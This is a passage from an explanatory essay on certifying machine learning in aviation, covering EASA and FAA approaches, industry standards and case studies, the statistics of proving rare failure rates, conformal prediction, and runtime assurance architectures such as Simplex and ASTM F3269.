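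The agency also classifies applications by how much of the work is left to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person who can override them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. Issue 02 and the first set of proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, both cover Levels 1 and 2. The NPA, which EASA published in November 2025, turns AI assurance into detailed specifications. It covers unsupervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from data without known answers. EASA left reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

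A draft has since loosened the limits on technique. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from a knowledge base of explicit facts and rules. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, using a score of its performance. Developers have no set of correct answers to inspect, so they have to justify the situations they simulated and how they scored the software's performance in them. mefby describes a version of learning assurance that covers training scenarios and knowledge bases as well as data.

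The same essay reports that the draft brings large language models into scope. It describes a route for off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. EASA thinks no one can currently certify a hypothetical AI that could do any job.

EASA announced no change to its bar on levels A and B, but mefby describes a proposal that would let an EASA board lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the applicant demonstrates that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and there would be a minimum level. This could matter a good deal if it let a level B function qualify as level C, though the other conditions may rule that out.

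The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. The assurance level usually depends on what happens if the function fails, and a system's benefits when it works do not make its failures less severe. The proposal still has some merit, because refusing a system that would prevent accidents also leads to deaths. EASA would need good evidence of the net benefit, which would have to come largely from systems already in use or running alongside human operators without affecting them.

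### The draft industry standard

A joint EUROCAE and SAE committee is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the same work. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) gave the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026. The draft follows the W-shaped process and shares much of EASA's vocabulary. It adds a machine-learning layer between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for individual pieces of software and hardware, and leaves the existing standards unchanged.

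Within that layer, developers first define the requirements and architecture of the ML constituent, then manage its data, and then design and train the model. They validate the requirements, as they would for any aircraft system, and verify the data sets, the data processing and the trained model against those requirements. They then hand the model over to the ordinary software and hardware processes.

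The committee found one check that doesn't fit the ordinary processes. After integration, someone has to compare the finished product with the trained network to see whether it still behaves the same way. A software team can show that its code matches a written description of the model, and a hardware team can do the same for its chip, but neither can tell whether the trained behavior has been preserved. For example, a developer who rounds the parameters may satisfy every requirement on the code and still produce a model that misses distant obstacles.

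The first edition covers levels C and D only, since the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Regulators take part in the committee, so this is more than a cautious choice by manufacturers. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is uneasy about how much the draft concentrates on the development process. It would prefer more attention to the deployed model itself, and has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then measure:

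- how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- how the model behaves inside its operational domain and outside it
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data covers the full range of valid inputs

The FAA has a point. Conventional software assurance relies heavily on process because engineers can't measure how many mistakes remain in a program, but they can measure a trained model's error directly, at least on the inputs they have. Two teams that follow the same process may also end up with models of very different quality. Assurance still needs process evidence to show where the test data came from and that the developers hadn't already used it. Most of the FAA's characteristics depend on that data being right.

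### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

The FAA has relied more on individual projects than on general guidance. One is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. The function suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. Collins wanted to use a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing.

Collins chose the function because poor advice from it would do little harm. The pilots decide whether to follow its suggestion, so the function is only at DAL D. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence is needed to certify a neural network without putting a flight at much risk.

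Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate. It also described the training data, how the company had collected and selected it, and the training procedure, including tools and settings. It gave test results to show that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance through the FAA's issue paper process, which records how an applicant and the agency will resolve an unusual certification question. The FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the agency's minimum performance standards for aircraft equipment. The paper settles how an applicant can show compliance but does not approve a finished product. Being only part of a larger piece of software did not exempt the network from any of the normal assurance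 requirements.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that new kinds of machine-learning software can get through the existing process if applicants supply good enough data and analysis. One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's account. Still, the project shows that the FAA is willing to consider a neural network.

Collins's work is much weaker evidence about critical functions. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so Collins never had to solve the coverage problem. The task was also unusually convenient because a conventional algorithm already did the job, so developers could use it to compute the right answer for as many inputs as they liked and compare the network's answers with those. Developers of a network that interprets camera images have no such algorithm and must rely on people or a simulator to provide the answers.

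### GE's runway-alignment study

In a July 2026 report for the FAA, Paul and colleagues from three GE businesses took on a far more demanding case. They designed a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. They assumed the system was DAL A to stress-test their method. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

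The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a trained network. The filter rejects images unlike those the network learned from. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management computer combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Only one of the system's two versions has a person who can override the autopilot.

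The team used public simulator data and a model already trained by other researchers, with 128 inputs and layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons. The images came only from a camera on the right wing. Those other researchers had trained a separate model for each kind of light, and one on all of them together. The table gives each model's error on images it had not trained on.

| Training images | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
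|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

These figures combine the squared errors in distance and angle, so they can be used to compare models but can't be converted into metres. The three daytime models did well in any daylight and badly at night. Training on all the images helped, and the combined model did better at night than the model trained only on night images, though its night error was still four to six times its daytime error. An average also hides the images with the largest errors, which are the most likely to send an aircraft off the runway.

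The team then worked through the possible failures, from the whole system down to the network.

| Level | Failure condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Catastrophic |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | Catastrophic |
| Perception subsystems together | Loss of steering data from all three | Catastrophic |
| Perception subsystems together | Dangerously misleading steering data | Catastrophic |
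| Single network | Noise or distortion that was absent from the training data | Wrong estimates |
| Single network | Inputs that have changed over time, for instance after a sensor update | The filter rejects the image, so there is no estimate |

An accurate network will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary image it has never processed before. The team regards such an error as acceptable behaviour rather than a fault, but still lists it as a failure condition if it could contribute to a failure at a higher level of the system. This is sensible because the consequences for passengers are the same whether or not the network was faulty.

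The team used the Overarching Properties to argue that the component is safe. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. Holloway set out the three properties in 2019. An applicant argues for each property from a set of premises and has to support every premise with evidence.

Intent means the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want the system to do. For a trained network, the premises also cover the development data, because the data serves as low-level requirements. The data must match the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples.

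Correctness means the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. The team wants separate data for development and final qualification, so that neither activity can influence the other. Engineers verify the model on the qualification data twice, first after training and then on the hardware that will fly or a suitable substitute. They must process the images identically each time, because a different method of shrinking them could invalidate the results.

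Innocuity means that anything in the product that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect. In conventional software, engineers can look for surplus code and examine what it does. They can't divide a network into required and surplus parts, so the team argued indirectly:

1. Engineers identify every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome.
2. They write a requirement to deal with each one, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its outputs.
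3. If every such failure has a remedy, no part of the component can cause an unacceptable outcome.

The logic is valid, but it depends on the first step identifying every failure condition. The team acknowledges in a footnote that this is hard to prove for such a system in the real world. A conventional safety assessment also depends on a complete list, but engineers who inspect ordinary code have a second chance to notice what the list left out.

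The example requirements have the same weakness. One says that the training data must include all known natural variations in the input that could affect the output. "Known" makes the requirement possible to meet, but it excludes variations that are dangerous because nobody anticipated them, such as unexpected glare off wet tarmac. Another requires the perception subsystem to calculate the aircraft's angle, without specifying how accurately. The team treats these as illustrations and doesn't defend their quality. It also lists as an open question how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for a conventional sensor, so that they can write suitable requirements.

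Redundancy is the main defence against a wrong estimate. The flight management computer must announce a failure if all three subsystems disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This rule catches the failure if each network makes a different mistake. It doesn't catch three networks that make the same mistake, which is quite possible in the dark if they learned from the same data. It also wouldn't apply if two networks agreed on a wrong position and only the third was right.

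When the computer catches the error and rejects the estimates, the aircraft has no steering data, and the team classifies loss of steering as catastrophic too. A pilot might take over in the supervised version, but the unsupervised version needs another way to stay on the runway, and that part of the design would have to meet level A by itself.

The study describes in detail what an applicant would have to prove for a neural network to meet the requirements for DAL A, but it does not show that a network can meet them. The team says that several difficult questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments. The study's most useful result may be that the network's safety depends so heavily on equipment that isn't a network. The team proposes to certify that equipment under the existing standards.

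### A general-purpose language model from a supplier

Suppose an avionics company buys a general-purpose language model to power a cockpit assistant that answers questions from the aircraft's manuals. EASA left such models out of Issue 02, but the W-shaped process is still a good way to find out which parts of the evidence the company could produce.

The company can declare an operational domain, such as questions from a trained crew about one type of aircraft. But the model has no such boundary, because its supplier trained it on text about almost everything, so the company would need a filter to keep out unsuitable questions. Paul and colleagues consider it an open problem to define what counts as abnormal in a complex input such as a camera image. A crew can phrase a question in far more ways than the company can list, and a strange question in an emergency may be the one that most needs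 an answer.

The data step fails almost completely. The supplier chose the training text, often years of it from many sources, and the buyer can't check whether it is complete, accurate or suited to aviation. Nor can the buyer trace how the supplier turned this text into the finished model. Suppliers generally train these models to predict the next word and then adjust them with further methods, including reinforcement learning, so the models fall outside the supervised learning that EASA initially agreed to accept. Access to the records would help, but nobody could review that much text against requirements for a cockpit assistant.

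Verification is still possible, though expensive. The limit that an independent test places on the error rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the company can estimate that rate for an enormous model just as it would for a tiny one. It has to write new questions, because the supplier may have trained the model on published ones. It also needs experts to mark the answers and a realistic sample of what crews will ask.

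Robustness is harder to define for language than for images. Adding the word "not" to a question barely changes the text but should completely change the answer, whereas paraphrasing the whole question should leave the answer the same. The company can test large numbers of paraphrases, but there is no simple distance ε within which every answer should stay the same.

How a company converts the model to the target hardware depends on what it has bought. If it has the model's parameters, it can freeze them, install them on its own processor and compare the outputs before and after, although fitting a large model into an aircraft would take considerable work. If it has only bought access to an online service, the supplier controls the hardware and software, and the company cannot convert the model without the supplier's cooperation.

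Innocuity is the most serious obstacle. A general-purpose model can write poetry, give medical advice and invent a plausible procedure for an engine fire, none of which a manual assistant is required to do. Nearly everything the model can do is therefore surplus. No team could list all the ways in which that surplus might mislead a crew, so no team could write requirements on the model to prevent each one. Under the approach that Paul and colleagues take, almost all the protection would have to come from the equipment that receives the model's answers and selects what to show the pilots.

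## How much testing can prove about rare failures

A company that buys a language model for its cockpit assistant can still test it by asking it questions and counting the wrong answers. This gives good estimates of how often common failures happen. But safety-critical functions must fail only rarely, and the rarer a failure has to be, the more tests it takes to show that it is rare enough.

### The zero-failure bound

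Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers observe no failures, they can reject any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *np* ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

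The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were 3/*n*, 95% of such test campaigns would produce at least one failure. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 3/*n*, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

An emergency shutdown system that is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is often practical. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4,700, provided the developers don't change the software. If they fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

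Rates per hour soon become impractical:

| Allowed failure rate | Failure-free hours required | One copy running day and night | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

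Even if a fleet of that size flew for 30 years without the failure, the record would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 30 times the rate aviation allows for a catastrophic failure.

### The argument that testing cannot reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini's classic 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could by itself justify enough confidence in them. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in another classic paper that year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the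 first failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Developers test a program, fix each bug they find, record how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

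Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely, because they have fewer chances to fail. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight control system that processes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years to meet the same reliability target. A cockpit assistant that answers a few questions per flight is closer to the slow system, but experts also have to judge whether each answer is right. To support a limit of one wrong answer in a million, they would have to mark 3 million answers. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person.

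According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating the software of systems at its strictest level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Strigini (2025) recalls in workshop slides that Airbus sold its computer-controlled aircraft with a claim of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure, and that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how the company had turned "that requirement into a claimed fact". The same slides describe scheduled air travel as remarkably safe, but that record was achieved with software that has traceable requirements and structural coverage. A trained component lacks most of that evidence, so the case for its safety has to rely more on test results.

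### Evidence that can reduce the testing

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) disputes the view that software reliability cannot be measured. He argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and warns that developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk.

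One way to reduce the testing is to count what assessors already know. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. People rarely have a complete prior, and with few or no failures, any details they invent can strongly affect the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only a few beliefs and then use the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most *p*, the number of failure-free trials required is about

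*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (*p* − ε)

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a self-driving car is at least as safe, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

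The saving comes entirely from the prior. At θ = 95%, the formula gives *n* = 0, so the assessor would need no tests. At aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the system is 100 times better than required would still need about 755 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years. An earlier paper on the same method, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), describes justifying sufficiently strong priors for self-driving cars as an unsolved problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such priors could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. The confidence would then rest mainly on equipment other than the AI, as in GE's runway study.

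Simulation is much cheaper than driving. Waymo, a self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion when Zhao and colleagues wrote. Engineers can also simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles. If the software handles 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 1 per 1,000 cut-ins, or 1 per 10 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 30 million miles to show this. But the engineers must know how often cut-ins happen, the simulated cut-ins must resemble real ones, and the result doesn't cover any other cause of crashes.

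Service history avoids the question of whether tests are realistic, but only while operating conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed its 69 million miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car is no less safe in the second city, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles there, and if the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million.

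A long failure-free record can also be misleading if the trials aren't independent. For example, a car that spends months on quiet roads in good weather will have a perfect record whether or not it can cope with a storm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As the failure-free results accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the software failed less than 1% of the time first rose and then fell towards zero.

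Failures can be hard to recognise. If a car's software brakes and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on the model they use.

The remaining approach is to require less reliability from the AI itself. Suppose a function runs once an hour and is allowed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per run. If a separate safety monitor misses at most one in a million of the AI's failures, the AI can have a failure rate of 10⁻³, which 3,000 tests are enough to show. However, the monitor has to be that reliable in the situations where the AI fails, and a condition such as fog might make both fail together.

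Adding layers doesn't always have this effect. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks for AI agents, covering the plan, the surroundings and the physical movement. Each layer deals with a different danger, so all three have to work, and their success probabilities multiply. If each layer works 99.9% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the system works about 99.7% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities from records that aren't independent as an open problem.

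### Testing a system whose answers vary

The arithmetic so far also holds for systems that can give different outputs for the same input. A model that samples its answers has some failure probability *p*(*x*) on each input *x*. If testers draw a new input at random for every trial and run the model once, the probability that a trial fails is the average of *p*(*x*), and the limit is still 3/*n*. Random outputs do raise the question of whether testers can run the same inputs several times instead of finding new ones.

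Suppose they draw *n* inputs, run each one *m* times and use the overall share of failures as their estimate. The uncertainty comes from two sources. Some inputs are harder than others, so the estimate depends on which inputs they happened to draw. The outcome on a given input also varies, but averaging *m* runs divides that part of the variance by *m*. The variance of the estimate is therefore

[Var *p*(*x*) + E(*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)))/*m*] ÷ *n*

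where Var and E are the variance and the average over inputs. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more inputs shrink both.

Suppose a model fails half the time on 10% of questions and never on the rest, so that it fails 5% of the time overall. Then Var *p*(*x*) is 0.0225 and the average of *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)) is 0.025. With 1,000 questions asked once each, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With the same number of runs spent on 100 questions asked ten times each, the standard error is 1.6 points. Even unlimited repeats of those 100 questions would only reduce it to 1.5 points.

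Suppose testers looking for rare failures ask a model 100 questions 30 times each and get no wrong answers. If failures come from questions that the model always gets wrong, the testers have only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 3%, not the 0.1% they would get by counting all 3,000 trials as independent.

Repeated runs still help show whether a failure is occasional or permanent. They can also save money when questions are expensive to produce. In the example with the 5% failure rate, if writing and checking a new question costs nine times as much as running the model once, running each question about three times gives the most precise estimate for the budget.

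### Voting

A system can also use repeated answers in operation by taking a majority vote. If each of three answers is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong in the same way. Even if wrong answers always agree with each other, the probability of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each of three answers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if the model always fails on the same 5% of inputs and never on the others, all three answers are wrong together and the vote is still wrong 5% of the time.

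Most models will fall somewhere in between. Three samples from one model may be independent for a given question, but the formula then has to use the failure probability for that question. Voting makes no difference on a question the model gets wrong half the time, and if the model gets a question wrong 80% of the time, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but makes errors slightly more likely on the hardest questions.

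Engineers tried a version of this long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions on a million inputs. Each version failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

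Testing can easily miss such shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

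### Benchmarks that measure consistency

Benchmarks for language models usually report how often a model succeeds on a single try, or at least once in several tries. Neither number shows whether the model will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November, tested 18 models for this kind of reliability on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

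The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Some drop is expected from repetition alone, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figures are still more relevant to an airline whose crews ask similar questions every day, because it needs the model to be right every time. When one success in four tries was enough, all five models passed every family of questions. They were evidently capable of the tasks, but a crew can't benefit from one right answer in four without knowing which one it is.

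These scores can't be converted into failure rates in service. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the exam has a higher share of difficult cases than normal use would. It is also too small to establish much about rare failures. If a model answered all 544 questions correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for questions of this kind would be about 0.6%, or about 2% if each family counts as one independent trial. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the machine containing it behaves correctly or fails safely.

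### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses test data differently. It attaches a margin of error to each output, so that other equipment, or a person, can tell how far to trust it. For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, a simple version works as follows:

1. Engineers choose the proportion α of cases in which they will accept a miss, such as 5%.
2. They run the finished network on *n* calibration images, for which they know the right answers and which they did not use in training, and record the size of each error.
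3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 images and α = 5%, this is the 95th.
4. If that error is 1.2 metres, the system reports every new estimate as a range of plus or minus 1.2 metres.

The range will contain the true distance with a probability of at least 1 − α. If nothing distinguishes the next image from the 99 calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds regardless of how the network works or how accurate it is, but a less accurate network gets a wider range. For a model that chooses between possible answers, the same method produces a set of answers instead of a range.

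The condition that nothing distinguishes the new image is called exchangeability. Formally, reordering the examples wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy this condition. Images from summer flights are not exchangeable with an image from the following winter, nor are successive frames of one landing exchangeable with a frame from another. The guarantee can also fail if the system's actions change what it encounters next.

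Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all situations. Suppose 90% of landings are by day and 10% at night, and the range contains the true distance in 99% of the day landings but only 59% of the night ones. The overall figure is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, as guaranteed, but the range misses the true distance in 41% of night landings. This is a realistic concern for the runway network that Paul and colleagues studied, because its night-time error was several times its daytime error.

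Engineers can calibrate separately for different situations, such as day and night, but only if they have thought to distinguish them. Zheng and colleagues point to work on bounds that vary with the system's state, and suggest including such bounds in the specification of a perception component's output. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful ranges for every individual input.

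A correct range can also be too wide to use. A range of plus or minus 40 metres may well contain the aircraft's true position, but it doesn't help steer the aircraft along a runway 45 metres wide. A small α also requires a lot of data, because the position in step 3 can't be higher than *n*. For each situation that the engineers calibrate separately, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration examples, and a rate of 1 in a billion requires almost a billion.

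## Putting a deterministic safety layer around a variable component

When nobody can show that an AI component fails rarely enough, engineers can limit the effects of its failures. In a technique called runtime assurance, they put a small, verified program between the AI and the equipment it controls to block commands that could lead to harm. This program can be deterministic even if the AI isn't, so engineers may be able to use the AI without first making its outputs repeatable.

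### The Simplex architecture

The idea of a deterministic safety layer is older than today's AI. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, which was proposed in 1998. The computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 as a way of "using simplicity to control complexity".

For example, an AI pilot might fly a delivery drone that must not cross a fence. The pilot is the untrusted component, and it proposes a speed every tenth of a second. A safety monitor checks each proposal, and a switch passes it to the motors only if the monitor approves it. Otherwise, the switch hands control to the fallback, a simple program that stops the drone. Engineers use conventional methods to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the AI.

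The monitor accepts a proposal only if the fallback could still keep the drone safe after the drone had carried it out. Checking which side of the fence the drone is on isn't enough, because a drone one metre from the fence and flying towards it at 10 metres per second can no longer stop in time.

If the drone is flying at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Suppose it is 12 metres from the fence and the AI proposes to keep going. A tenth of a second later the drone would be 11 metres away and could still stop, so the monitor accepts the proposal. It also accepts the next one, which would leave the drone exactly the 10 metres it needs. The one after that would take the drone to 9 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the fallback stops the drone at the fence.

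If the drone starts in a position where it can stop, and every proposal the safety layer admits leaves it in such a position, it will always be able to stop. This is true whatever the AI proposes, even if its proposals vary from run to run.

### Timing, separation and coverage

Aviation's main guide to building such a system is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call F3269. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it for drones but notes that it may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft. Because it is an industry standard, the aviation authority must still accept it as a means of compliance before an applicant can rely on it.

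In the drone example, braking started instantly. If the system instead takes 0.2 seconds to detect the problem, switch over and apply the brakes, the drone flies another 2 metres before it starts to slow and hits the fence at about 4.5 metres per second. ASTM therefore requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The AI's response time can vary widely, especially if it is a language model, so the monitor must not wait for it. If no proposal arrives by the deadline, the fallback should take over.

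If the AI and the monitor share a processor, a fault in the AI could delay the monitor or overwrite its data. Engineers can guard against this by partitioning them, giving each its own protected memory and guaranteed processing time. ASTM recommends partitioning but does not require it. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA architecture for drone flight tests in which the runtime assurance runs independently of the unassured autopilot.

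The AI must be able to command the motors only through the switch. Under F3269, only the safety monitor controls the switch, which always passes on commands from exactly one source. If a forgotten maintenance connection let the AI command the motors directly, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Even a well-built system protects the drone only where both the monitor and the fallback work. ASTM calls this overlap the system's coverage and requires designers to determine it. Suppose the monitor needs a satellite signal and the fallback is to land immediately. Over a lake, the monitor works but the fallback doesn't. In a narrow street between tall buildings, there may be room to land but no signal. Designers have to fill such gaps with another monitor or fallback, or prohibit flights there.

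According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and fallback still need the same assurance level as the function the AI performs. If that function is at level A, they must be too. The advantage is that engineers can apply level A methods to a small program with written requirements instead of to a neural network.

### Results in flight

ASTM's example of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. From a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, the pull-up alone takes roughly 140 metres of height, so the system has to act before the aircraft gets that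 close to the ground.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. A failure rate can't be calculated from a count of saves, because the count omits the times when the system should have acted and didn't. The count is still good evidence that the design works in service.

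False interventions matter too, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, lists activating only when necessary among the system's design rules. ASTM also recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the untrusted component and the fallback.

The Air Force has also flown this kind of system with AI as the untrusted component. Machine-learning agents have controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the AI, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it installed the AI. The test pilot school's chief test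 pilot told The Air Current that every flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. That pace would hardly have been possible if every change had needed a new safety case. But the flights provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if none of the 21 had a safety failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight. Most of the confidence comes from the older safety system and the pilot on board, and how well a person works as a fallback needs to be examined separately.

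The school has since gone further in treating the AI as replaceable. Aerospace Testing International reports that in April 2026 the school added an agent from another supplier and tested stronger rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users.

### Moving the safety argument to the monitor

Supporters of runtime assurance often claim more than that a monitor reduces risk. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) contains a strong version: the learned component "may still contain surprises", but the architecture ensures that these have no effect on the system's safety. The reasoning is as follows:

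1. From every state in which the system may operate, the fallback can keep it safe.
2. The monitor admits only actions that lead to another such state.
3. The AI cannot act except through the monitor.
4. The system therefore stays safe whatever the AI proposes.

If this is right, it doesn't matter how the AI works or whether it gives the same answer twice. Developers could also replace the AI without repeating the safety argument. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification as a benefit of F3269.

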